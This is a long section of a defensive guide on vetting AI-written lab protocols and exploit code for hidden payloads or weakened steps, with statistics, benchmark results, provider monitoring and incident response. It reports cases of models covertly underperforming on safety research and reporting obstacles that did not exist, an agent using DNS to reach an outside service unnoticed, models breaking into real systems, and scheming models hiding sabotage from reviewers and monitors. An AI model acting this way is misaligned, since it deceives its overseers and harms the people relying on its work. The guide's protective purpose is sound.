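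Careful research often fails for ordinary reasons. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published its overall results in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50. Its researchers judged 112 of the original effects by up to five criteria, and 46% met more criteria than they failed. None of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough to repeat it without more information from the original researchers. The project team wrote fuller protocols and had other scientists review them, but about two-thirds of the protocols still needed changes once the work began.

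Those experiments were difficult, and some of the original effects may never have been real, so the figure is much higher than the failure rate of a routine protein assay. But a laboratory doing that kind of research can't treat one failed run as a sign of sabotage.

Even several failed runs may not show whether a protocol is faulty. Suppose a purification fails in 20% of runs when the protocol is sound and in 50% when it contains a weakened step. The laboratory runs it five times, and three runs fail. The chance of exactly three failures is about 5% with the sound protocol and 31% with the weakened one, so the result is six times as likely if a step is weak. If the biologist had thought beforehand that one such protocol in twenty was faulty, this result should raise the chance that this one is faulty to about one in four, so bad luck would still be the more likely explanation after two weeks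 of work.

Human sabotage is also hard to tell from bad luck. In December 2009 a graduate student at the University of Michigan began getting results that made no sense from a routine protein test. Her experiments kept going wrong over the following months, which made her suspicious, but investigators had to consider whether she herself was responsible. There was no proof of sabotage until April 2010, when hidden cameras recorded a colleague tampering with her materials, and he confessed. The US Office of Research Integrity later found that he had interfered with five of her experiments, switched the labels on four dishes of cells and added alcohol to the liquid in which her cells grew.

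A biologist who suspects a protocol has one advantage over that student, because the text doesn't change and anyone can reread it after a failure to look for a wrong number. In the student's case, nobody could reconstruct afterwards which dish had carried which label.

### Comparing each step with an established method

The biologist needs a reference protocol that the model did not supply. A method that the same laboratory already uses successfully is usually best, but a kit manufacturer's instructions or a published protocol will also do. The biologist puts the reference and the model's protocol side by side, one step per row, and compares the materials, amounts, temperatures, times and order. Every difference needs a reason that somebody has checked.

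Polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard way to copy a chosen stretch of DNA, is a good example. The worker mixes the DNA with an enzyme and primers, which are short pieces of DNA that mark the two ends of the stretch. A machine then heats and cools the mixture repeatedly, and each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies. Part of the comparison might look like this.

| Step | Laboratory's method | Model's protocol | Model's reason | What the biologist does |
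|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primer concentration | 0.5 µM | 0.5 µM | None needed | Accepts it |
| Temperature at which primers attach | 58 °C | 62 °C | The new primers bind more tightly | Recalculates it from the primer sequences |
| Number of cycles | 30 | 35 | The sample contains little DNA | Measures the DNA in the sample |
| Final five minutes at the copying temperature | Included | Missing | None | Restores it |

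The last row, a missing step, is easy to overlook because people reading a protocol check the steps in front of them. The biologist should therefore also go through the reference and check that each of its steps appears in the model's version.

Departures from a published protocol are normal and do not by themselves prove that a protocol contains a hidden payload. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, from the laboratory software company Benchling, describes how scientists get a published protocol to work through trial and error, swapping in reagents they already have and adjusting times and concentrations. A biologist who rejected every protocol with such changes would reject most useful ones.

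A change in one step can also require a change several steps later. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published protocols. They gave nine AI models each protocol with a scientist's question about it, and marked the answers partly on whether they dealt with the effects on later steps. Claude Opus 5 earned 59% of the available marks, and the other models earned 34% to 47%. The tasks were deliberately difficult and no people took the test for comparison, so the scores may be a poor guide to everyday adjustments. The models did worse when the answer depended on practical experience. A biologist can reasonably ask a second model which later steps a change affects, but someone who has done the procedure should decide whether to accept the change.

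The reference protocol can be faulty too. *Biocoder*, a paper that introduces a programming language for biology protocols, describes three bugs and ambiguities found when real protocols were rewritten as code. One protocol, for extracting DNA from plants, told the reader to "repeat the extraction" without saying where to restart. In an informal poll of dozens of biologists, the usual answer was step 4, but the protocol's author had meant step 3. A vague instruction makes the worker guess, and the worker gets the blame if the experiment fails. Users can reduce this risk by asking the model for instructions that name the step, container, amount and time, with no phrases like "repeat as before" or "an appropriate volume".

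If nobody has written down the laboratory's own method, a video can preserve it. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* warns that protocols written from an AI's general knowledge may contain invented details. It describes an AI system that instead writes the protocol from a recording of a researcher performing and explaining the procedure. Human raters gave the resulting protocols an average of 4.1 out of 5 across ten procedures. Since the protocols weren't perfect, the researcher in the video should correct the text before anyone uses it as a reference.

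### Working through one altered dilution

After the comparison, the biologist recomputes every concentration and volume. This takes minutes, uses no materials, and catches errors that can survive a whole experiment unnoticed. The rule for a dilution is:

final concentration = starting concentration × volume added / total volume

The Bradford assay, used here again as an example, relies on a blue dye and on solutions of known protein concentration, called standards. The laboratory buys a standard protein at 2 mg/mL. Its own method mixes 100 µL of this stock with 100 µL of buffer, which gives 2 × 100 / 200 = 1 mg/mL, and prepares all the weaker standards from this solution.

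Suppose the model's protocol calls for mixing 100 µL of 2 mg/mL protein stock with 300 µL of buffer and labeling the tube 1 mg/mL. The true concentration is 2 × 100 / 400 = 0.5 mg/mL, so every standard made from this tube has half the protein concentration stated on its label.

Suppose the sample contains 4 mg/mL of protein. The worker dilutes it tenfold, to 0.4 mg/mL, to bring it within the range of the standards. It turns as blue as the standard labelled 0.8, which also contains 0.4 mg/mL. The worker reads off 0.8, multiplies by ten and records 8 mg/mL. If next week's experiment needs 40 µg of the protein, the worker will add 5 µL, which actually contains 20 µg. That experiment gives a weak result, and nobody has much reason to suspect the previous week's assay.

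The usual checks differ greatly in whether they would catch this.

| Check | What the biologist sees | Catches the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the protocol for sense | An ordinary dilution step | Probably not |
| Comparing it with the laboratory's method | 300 µL of buffer instead of 100 µL | Yes |
| Recomputing the concentration | 0.5 mg/mL instead of 1 mg/mL | Yes |
| Measuring a tube with no protein | No protein, as expected | No |
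| Measuring the sample three times | Three results that agree | No |
| Looking at the curve | A smooth curve | No |
| Measuring a control made from the same diluted stock | The value on its label | No |
| Measuring an independent control of 0.6 mg/mL | 1.2 mg/mL | Yes |
| Comparing the colour readings with earlier runs | Standards much paler than usual | Yes, if the laboratory keeps records |

Some checks miss the error because they compare the assay only with itself. A worker who repeats the measurement consistently will get the same wrong answer each time. A control made from the faulty stock is wrong by the same factor as the standards, so it seems to confirm them. The laboratory needs an independent control, such as a sealed solution from another supplier or a sample that a colleague has measured by a different method. In this example the independent control reads 1.2, and a reading above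 the top standard is itself a warning, even when it is only slightly above.

The person recomputing the protocol's figures should use a calculator or spreadsheet, not the model's working. They should also check the units, because writing milligrams instead of micrograms makes an amount a thousand times larger. Finally, they should check that the protocol prepares enough of each solution for the steps that use it.

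Checking the arithmetic won't reveal a wrong salt concentration if the protocol's volumes are correct for that concentration. The biologist has to find that kind of error by comparing the protocol with the reference or by running controls.

### Controls and small pilots

Controls are the laboratory's version of the known-answer tests used on exploits. A positive control is a sample that should give a result, and a negative control is one that should give none. In PCR, the positive control contains DNA that the laboratory has copied before, and the negative control contains everything except DNA. The biologist uses both to judge how far to trust the result from the real sample.

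| DNA in the positive control? | DNA in the negative control? | What the biologist can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The reaction worked, so the sample's result is meaningful |
| No | No | The reaction failed, so a blank result from the sample means nothing |
| Yes | Yes | DNA has got in from elsewhere, so a positive result from the sample means nothing |
| No | Yes | Someone may have swapped the tubes, so the worker should start again |

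A positive control that starts with plenty of DNA can fail to reveal a weakened step. If each PCR cycle multiplies the DNA by 1.9 instead of 2, thirty cycles produce only 0.95³⁰, or about a fifth, of the normal amount. The control will still give a clear result, but a real sample with very little DNA may give none. The laboratory should therefore add a weak positive control containing the smallest amount of DNA it needs to detect.

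The biologist should choose the controls from the laboratory's own method, because a protocol with a weakened step may also include a control that the weakness doesn't affect. It also helps if a colleague labels the tubes with code numbers, so that whoever reads the results doesn't know which are the controls.

A pilot is a small trial of the whole protocol with material the laboratory can spare. The worker learns much more from it by running the laboratory's own method alongside. For a purification, the worker can grow one batch of bacteria, split it in half, and take each half through one of the two protocols on the same day with the same bottles of reagents. If both halves fail, the cause is probably something they shared, such as a bad enzyme. If only the model's version fails, that protocol is the most likely cause. The comparison removes much of the ordinary variation that made three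 failures in five so hard to interpret.

If the model's version fails, the worker can restore the laboratory's steps one at a time until it works. With four departures, that takes at most four more small runs, unless two departures cause trouble only in combination. A video of the pilot helps rule out an error by the worker. The proteomics researchers also propose having an AI watch the worker and point out omissions, though an AI that checks only against the model's protocol will miss mistakes in the protocol itself.

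A protocol that works in a pilot may still fail at full scale. The contents of a large flask warm more slowly than those of a small tube and are harder to mix, so five minutes at a given temperature may be long enough for the tube but too short for the flask. The laboratory should increase the scale in stages and run the controls at each stage.

### Safety steps and the limits of sampling

Some steps protect people or later experiments, and a failure in one of them may not visibly affect the result. In sterile filtration, for example, a worker pushes a liquid through a filter with pores too small for bacteria to pass, then fills a batch of vials. Liquid from a torn filter can look just as clear, so the worker keeps some vials warm for several days and checks them for growth.

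Suppose 5% of the vials are contaminated and the worker tests 20 chosen at random. The chance that all 20 are clean and the batch passes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, by the same arithmetic as for clean sandbox runs. Detecting lower contamination rates takes far larger samples.

| Vials tested | Chance of missing 5% contamination | Chance of missing 1% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
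| 90 | 1% | 40% |
| 299 | Less than 0.1% | 5% |

This calculation assumes a very large batch. In a batch of 100 vials, five of them contaminated, the chance of missing all five with 20 tests is slightly lower, about 32%, because each clean vial removed raises the share of contaminated vials among those left. The laboratory can't test all 100 because testing uses up the vials.

The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only 80% of contaminated vials, the chance that 20 tests all come out clean rises to 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. The calculation further assumes the worker picks vials at random. If the filter tore near the end, the contaminated vials will all be among the last filled, and testing 20 vials from the beginning would miss them. The worker should take vials from the whole batch, with extra ones from the end.

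Testing a step is often better than testing its products. After filtering, the worker can push air against the wet filter and measure the pressure at which bubbles appear. A damaged filter lets air through at too low a pressure. This one test covers every vial filled through the filter, though it can't detect later contamination.

A flawed safety step can pass routine checks for years. In May 2015 a private laboratory found live bacteria in material that Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, had shipped as inactivated. The Defense Department's review that July found that Dugway had been sending out such material for more than a decade. The batches had passed the site's own tests before shipping, but when investigators tested those still in storage, about half contained live bacteria. A test that could not detect the failure would have produced the same long record of passes as a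 safety step that worked.

A laboratory can test its checks by deliberately introducing a fault. For sterile filtration, a colleague can secretly add a little baker's yeast to one vial and see whether the usual check detects it. If it doesn't, the earlier clean results are very weak evidence of sterility.

Someone who did not request the protocol and does not need the experiment to succeed, such as a biosafety officer, should validate each safety-critical step. They should use a different test from the one in the protocol and have the authority to stop the work. The validation must come before the pilot, because a pilot exposes the worker to whatever the step was supposed to prevent. The provider's permission to request the protocol does not mean that anyone has tested its safety steps. If the model changes a safety step that the laboratory has already approved, the simplest rule is to keep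 the approved step, however good the model's reason sounds.

### How well models and experts find planted errors

An AI reviewer could do some of the comparison, and researchers have tested how well AI does this by planting errors in protocols. In an early test, Igor Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024), each protocol contained harmless changes and one mistake that would make the experiment fail, and the reader had to find the mistake. Graduate students in biology found 38% of the mistakes, and OpenAI's o1-preview found 36%. The test is still in use, for instance in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

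Published protocols may be in a model's training data, which makes a changed number easier to notice. OpenAI therefore built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not available online. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used, then wrote three questions for each, describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. The 80th-percentile score among human experts was 36.4%, and every model in the comparison scored lower. The two tests differ too much to compare their scores directly, but in both, most of the human participants missed most of the errors.

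*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models a simpler question. Each model saw one step from a protocol, with a summary of what came before and after, and had to say whether the step was correct. Guessing would have scored about 50%, and the models scored between 56% and 65%. Some rarely called a step wrong. GPT-4-turbo was right 80% of the time when it did, but it found only 16% of the altered steps. The models also had to explain their answers, and their explanations often didn't match the actual error even when the answer was right. As with code, the AI reviewer should therefore have to name the error, so that a person can check it.

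Those models are now old, but one result supports comparing a protocol with an established method. When Liu and colleagues gave a model a tool for searching a collection of about 27,000 human-written protocols, its accuracy rose from 65% to 82%, and the share of altered steps it found rose from 51% to 84%. The test protocols came from the same collection, so the tool may sometimes have found the original version of the step being checked. On 108 questions from an outside test, accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%.

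Newer models do better on some kinds of error than on others. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 2,000 protocols and asked each model to identify the type of error and repair it. Their own system, also called LabCompiler, checks each repair against the original protocol and can use stored lessons from earlier mistakes. The table shows how often each system identified the type of error.

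| Planted error | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LabCompiler with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong value or reagent | 79% | 73% | 86% |
| A missing step | 78% | 80% | 94% |
| Two distant steps that disagree | 54% | 48% | 67% |
| A vague instruction | 47% | 48% | 64% |

Repairing the protocol was often harder than identifying the error. Claude Opus 5 scored only 39 out of 100 on repairing missing steps, so a biologist should restore a missing step from the laboratory's method rather than the reviewer's suggestion. LabCompiler's memory also helped with natural mistakes. On 259 errors from protocols written by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, LabCompiler identified the type of error 54% of the time without the memory and 77% with it. A laboratory could easily do the same by keeping a list of its own past mistakes and giving it to every reviewer.

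Every protocol in that test contained an error, so the scores don't measure false alarms. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured both error detection and false alarms on 2,649 short protocols, about half of them faulty. They trained a small model, also called BioPRM, to check the protocols.

| Reviewer | Faulty protocols flagged | Sound protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% |
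| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% |

If one protocol in twenty were faulty, about 8% of GPT-6-luna's flags would be correct, compared with about 31% of BioPRM's. BioPRM had an advantage because its training examples contained the same kinds of planted error as the test. The test protocols had at most seven steps, but real ones are often much longer. Shao and colleagues present the tool as support for expert review and do not guarantee that an experiment will succeed.

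BioPRM was weakest on steps that depended on something no earlier step had done, and detected only 49% of these. LabCompiler's results show a similar difficulty with steps that contradict each other. The best countermeasure is probably to list the contents of each tube, with their amount and temperature, and update the list after every step. This makes it easy to spot errors such as an instruction to wash cells that no earlier step has collected.

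Most of these errors came from automated changes to sound protocols, and nobody selected them for being hard to catch. A scheming model might deliberately weaken a step where reviewers tend to miss the change, so detection rates for deliberate sabotage could be lower.

### What a robot simulator can check

Many laboratories have robots that measure out liquids, and a model can write the robots' instructions along with the protocol. Those instructions are code, so they need the sandbox and the code review too. A reviewer can also run them in a simulator, which carries out the instructions without moving any liquid.

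A simulator can find common practical faults, such as a command to use a container that isn't there or a volume larger than the pipette can hold. Li and colleagues asked several systems to write instructions for the parts of a protocol that a robot could perform, then checked the code against the limits of each device, using a simulator where one was available. LabCompiler's code passed 63% of the time, Claude Opus 5's 50% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 48%.

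Code can pass and still perform the wrong experiment. AI judges also scored how well each program matched the intended procedure, and LabCompiler got 54 out of 100. Li and colleagues warn that a flawed protocol can produce valid code for a scientifically invalid experiment. They did not test any of the results in a real laboratory.

A simulator would accept both the original and the altered Bradford assay, because a robot can add 300 µL of buffer as easily as 100 µL. The simulator has no information about the stock's concentration unless someone enters it. It also can't predict whether an enzyme is still active, whether a protein will clump when it gets warm, or whether cells will survive a wash. Those depend on the biology, and only an experiment with controls can test them.

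The simulator's log is still useful because it lists every transfer. A reviewer can use a spreadsheet to add up what ends up in each tube and compare the totals with the protocol. This also catches code that departs from a correct protocol. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a single instruction to add 100 µL of blue dye to every occupied well (a small hollow in a plastic plate) became 17 separate transfers, and a person reading the code could easily overlook a missing well.

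Before using real samples, the worker can run the robot with coloured water and weigh the plate. A hundred microlitres of water weighs about 0.1 g, so 17 transfers of that volume should add about 1.7 g. If the plate gains only 1.6 g, one transfer may be missing, and the worker can identify it by looking for a colourless well.

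## Combining the checks and deciding whether to use the output

A tester who has finished the checks has to decide from several partial results whether to use the output. Estimating how many payloads get past every check and how often an alarm is correct helps with that decision.

### How much several checks miss together

If three checks each miss 20% of hidden payloads and fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

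Real checks are rarely fully independent, because some payloads are hard to find by almost any method. Suppose a quarter of payloads are hard, and each of three checks misses 80% of those and none of the rest. Each check then misses 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of all payloads, and 0.25 × 0.8³ = 12.8% get past all three. That is 16 times the 0.8% that would get past three independent checks. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, since each misses 20% in both cases.

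| Number of checks | Payloads missed by all, if independent | Payloads missed by all, if a quarter are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.7% |

Adding a check that finds hard and easy payloads equally well lowers the joint miss rate much more than adding another check like the existing ones. If the third check misses 20% of both hard and easy payloads, the joint miss rate falls from 12.8% to 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 3.2%. It would take ten of the original checks to get below 3.2%.

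The tester should therefore choose checks that fail for different reasons. If a payload stays dormant during a sandbox run, comparing the record of that run with the permitted-effects list, a public exploit and another model's version will miss it all three times. A tester with time for only three checks would do better to compare the record with the list, cut the exploit down and read the removed lines, and run a known-answer test. A biologist can get similar variety by comparing the protocol with the laboratory's method, recomputing the amounts and running an independent control.

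Nobody seems to have measured how much these checks overlap on AI-written exploits, but a firm can make a rough estimate. A colleague adds a harmless extra function, such as a connection to another machine in the sandbox, to each of 30 old exploits, and the firm runs its usual checks on them. If the checks together find all 30 additions, the firm can use the same arithmetic as for clean sandbox runs to estimate that the combined checks miss less than about 10%. This estimate applies only to payloads hidden about as well as the colleague's, and a scheming model might hide one better.

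### How often an alarm is real

Nobody knows how often outputs contain hidden payloads, but suppose that one in 10,000 does, and that a check detects 90% of payloads and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean outputs. A million outputs would divide like this.

| | Contains a payload | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

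Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. Ignoring them would still be a mistake, because an alarm makes a payload about 90 times as likely.

Rejecting a harmless exploit usually means little more than asking for another one. If the chance of a payload is 0.9%, rejecting the exploit is the better choice on average when a payload would do more than about 112 times as much harm as the inconvenience of getting a replacement. If a replacement takes an hour to obtain and check, the threshold is 112 hours of work, and a firm could spend longer than that replacing several clients' credentials and rebuilding its machines. It can therefore make sense to reject an exploit even when the alarm is almost certainly false.

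The tester can reject some outputs without such a calculation. For example, if the sandbox record shows an exploit reading a decoy key, the exploit has violated the list. The low base rate matters later, when someone asks whether the model intended the violation.

The tester should usually investigate alarms about packages and borrowed code before alarms about lines the model wrote itself. El Yadmani and colleagues estimated that about 2.5% of exploit repositories on GitHub were malicious. At that rate, if the same check raised an alarm on a GitHub exploit repository, the alarm would have about a 70% chance of being real.

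If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a payload increases from 0.9% to about 45%. But a malware scanner and an AI reviewer may both be flagging the reverse shell that the tester requested, in which case the second alarm adds almost no information. If the request doesn't explain an alarm, the tester can try to reproduce the flagged behaviour in the sandbox and call in an expert only if the cause is still unclear.

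The volume of work also affects how alarms can be handled. A firm that requests 1,000 exploits a year would get about ten false alarms a year from this check, few enough to investigate individually. A provider screening a million outputs would get 10,000 and would have to automate most of the second look. At the assumed rate, the firm would receive a real payload about once in ten years, by which time its reviewers may expect every alarm to be false. Mixing a few of the colleague's altered exploits into ordinary work, without warning, would give reviewers a reason to keep investigating alarms carefully.

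### What the provider can see

The provider and the customer have different evidence.

| Evidence | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Yes, for as long as it keeps the data | Yes |
| The model's written reasoning | Usually in full | Often only a summary, or nothing |
| Similar payloads sent to other customers | Yes, if it keeps and searches the data | No |
| What the code does after the customer copies it | No | Yes |

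The model's reasoning may be the most valuable item. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that when a model reasons in human language, others can monitor its reasoning for intent to misbehave. A model that hides a payload well in its code might still mention the payload while planning.

OpenAI monitors some customers' agents in this way. According to its *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reads a model's reasoning and actions to check whether the model is interpreting the user's instructions properly. It focuses on consequential actions, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes.

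Coverage depends on how the customer's software sends its requests. For supported models, OpenAI monitors all requests sent through its Responses API for misalignment. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the software also uses one of three features that preserve context between requests. Otherwise the customer can receive alerts, but the agent keeps running. OpenAI does not monitor requests sent through another API, Chat Completions, for misalignment. A testing firm should check which of these its tools use, since switching may add a safeguard with little effort.

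The monitoring is also asynchronous. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action beforehand, so an action may be complete before the system detects it, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that used DNS, the system for looking up domain names, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

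A flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and tells customers to keep their own safeguards. If an exploit contains a payload that runs a week later on the tester's laptop, the provider has to catch it in the exploit's text or the model's reasoning.

Weakened steps may be especially hard for a provider to spot. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that during safety research, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. In a coding test, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research and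 about 16% when a matched task was described as capabilities work.

That finding is less reassuring than AISI's April study, in which no model began to sabotage research unprompted. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model judged the tasks suspicious and underperformed instead of refusing openly. The same could happen with exploits, which look more suspicious than most safety research, so the known-answer test is still needed even when the model's reasoning looks innocent.

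### What the provider keeps

A provider can search old conversations only if it has kept them. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its cyber programme, except organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Exempt organisations can use the programme with zero data retention for internal work. By default, the programme also requires that people can review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support this, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

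OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, and a project that uses zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. Under zero data retention, a misalignment alert may arrive without a reason. Even an ordinary alert gives only a category, and OpenAI does not present its alerts as a complete history.

Retention puts details of a client's unrepaired flaws on another company's servers, which some clients will not accept. But it also lets a provider check past records when someone reports a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while preparing material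 for METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. The fourth incident happened in January, so Anthropic took about seven months to find it even though it had the record all along.

A firm that chooses zero retention should keep its own copy of every request, response and identifier, because nobody else may have one.

### How far to rely on the provider's assurance

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low" and that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

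In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

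Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. This makes the review's criticism credible, though METR could not check the underlying evidence. METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models improve.

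The report's low rating is for the risk of catastrophic harm, which Anthropic argues is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use. Stealing one client's passwords would not count as catastrophic, so that risk could be low even if hidden payloads were common enough to matter to a testing firm.

Outside evidence about other providers is also thin. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Any of the companies could have withdrawn from the study without the public knowing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that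 outsiders can cleanly verify.

A provider may also become less able to monitor its own models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for the AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A tester can reasonably rely on the provider's assurance to assume that payloads are rare, but not to skip a check.

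### Choosing what to do with the output

The same evidence can justify different decisions, depending on how much harm a missed payload could do. The firm should set its rules before a job begins, because a tester with a working exploit and a deadline the next day will be tempted to explain away a finding. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

| Planned use | Every check clean | A part that nobody can explain | An action outside the list, or a failed known-answer test |
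|---|---|---|---|
| Test system with no real data or credentials | Use | Use in isolation only | Reject |
| Client's live system | Use | Rewrite by hand | Reject |
| System whose failure could endanger people | Rewrite by hand | Reject | Reject |
| Routine laboratory measurement | Use | Use in isolation only | Reject |
| Laboratory step that protects people | Rewrite by hand | Reject | Reject |

"Use in isolation only" means that the code never leaves the sandbox. For a protocol, it means running a pilot on spare material, with nobody relying on the result.

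To rewrite exploit code by hand, a person learns the technique from the model's version, then writes new code from the vendor's description of the flaw without copying any of the model's lines. This normally removes any payload the checks missed, because the writer has no reason to reproduce it. For a laboratory protocol, rewriting usually means returning to the step the biosafety officer has already approved.

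Rewriting every exploit for a critical system seems justified, even when all the checks are clean, if a 12.8% miss rate could put lives at risk. Rewriting takes time, and a tired programmer may introduce a bug that crashes the system, so the rewritten version has to go through the same sandbox runs and known-answer tests. A firm without anyone able to do this work should use an exploit that others have already checked, or leave out the test that requires the exploit.

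A check that the tester could not run does not count as a clean result. If the exploit attacks an appliance that the firm cannot copy, for example, the tester should use the middle column unless another check covers the same kind of payload. A colleague who does not need the exploit for the job should approve the decision and record the reason for it.

### Limiting the damage from a missed payload

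Some payloads will get past every check, so the firm should set up its systems to limit what a missed payload can do. If blocking outbound connections stopped nine in ten of the payloads that the checks missed, the 12.8% would fall to about 1.3%. Blocking connections would not help against a weakened step.

The firewall should also block lookups of outside domains, because a program can send out stolen data by putting it in the domain name it looks up. The agent in OpenAI's account shows that a model can find this method without help.

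Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a key that a payload steals. If a firm replaces a key every seven days, and a payload steals it at a random moment, the thief has three and a half days on average to use it. With a key that lasts an hour, the average is 30 minutes. Anthropic already requires organisations to replace the keys that give programs access to Claude at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends a system that issues temporary credentials instead.

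Those rules protect access to the model, so the firm has to apply the same idea to its clients' keys. A thief can do a lot in 30 minutes, including creating a new key that lasts for years, so the temporary key should not have permission to create others.

Restricting where a key works also helps. OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere. A client can do the same with the credentials it gives a tester, though this won't stop a payload that uses them from the tester's own machine.

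The firm should use a separate machine for each client, or at least a separate virtual machine, and erase it after the work is done. It should keep notes, invoices and email on another computer that never runs exploits.

A laboratory can limit the damage from a weakened step by holding back part of every irreplaceable sample until an independent control has confirmed the result. It should also keep computers that control robots off the main network.

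### What to do after a find

If the payload acted only in the sandbox, the tester can respond without rushing. If the exploit has already run on a machine with real credentials, someone should immediately disconnect that machine and start cancelling its credentials while a colleague preserves the evidence.

The machine should stay on at first because turning it off erases its memory, which may hold the only readable copy of an encrypted payload. The colleague copies the memory and disk, then saves the exploit with its cryptographic hash, every package, the request, the permitted-effects list and the sandbox record. The model's exact name, the request identifiers and the times, with the time zone, will help the provider find the conversation. OpenAI similarly advises customers whose agent it has stopped to send no further actions, not to retry automatically, and to keep the identifiers and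 tool calls.

The firm should secure the evidence before anyone asks the model to explain or repair anything, particularly if the model can still change files. Rein argues that transcripts and other output from a potentially hostile model should be treated as untrusted input, and that the systems recording them need the same protection as critical security equipment. The firm should therefore store the evidence somewhere the model has never had permission to write. Rein also notes that recent incidents left a good deal of evidence in logs and reasoning, so preserving it is probably worthwhile.

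The firm then replaces every credential that the machine could reach, including saved browser sessions, because the record may not show everything the payload read. It should do this from a different computer, or the payload may capture the new credentials too. Staff should also search login records for any use of the old credentials since the exploit first ran.

The firm should rebuild the infected machine from a trusted copy of the operating system and restore only plain data files. It also needs to inspect any other machine the infected one could reach.

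The firm should tell affected clients promptly, and notify the provider even if the cause is unclear. The provider may be able to search other customers' output for the same address or package, and the firm can search its own earlier exploits.

### Finding out how the payload got there

The cause of a hidden payload determines what else the firm should distrust. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes three things that monitoring should detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A tester also has to consider attackers who never touched the model.

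| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Bad dependency | The payload is in a package's own files, and other users of the package are affected | Every project that uses the package |
| Injected instruction | The model read a page or file with text addressed to an AI, and the payload does what the text asked | Everything the model wrote after reading it |
| Model error | The flaw helps nobody, and the model makes similar mistakes elsewhere | Similar work from the same model |
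| Model intent | The function works, the model disguised it, and the other causes don't explain it | Everything from that model and its close relatives |

The tester should check the dependency first, because it is the easiest to confirm. If a fresh copy of the package behaves the same way in a simple program that the tester wrote, the model did not write the payload. The model may still have chosen the package deliberately, but a careless choice is much more likely if human programmers have also used it by mistake.

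To check whether an injected instruction caused the payload, the tester repeats the original request 20 times with the suspicious page and 20 times without it, using a new conversation each time. If the payload appears in 12 of the runs with the page and none of the runs without it, the page is almost certainly the cause. The model should have no real credentials or internet access during this test.

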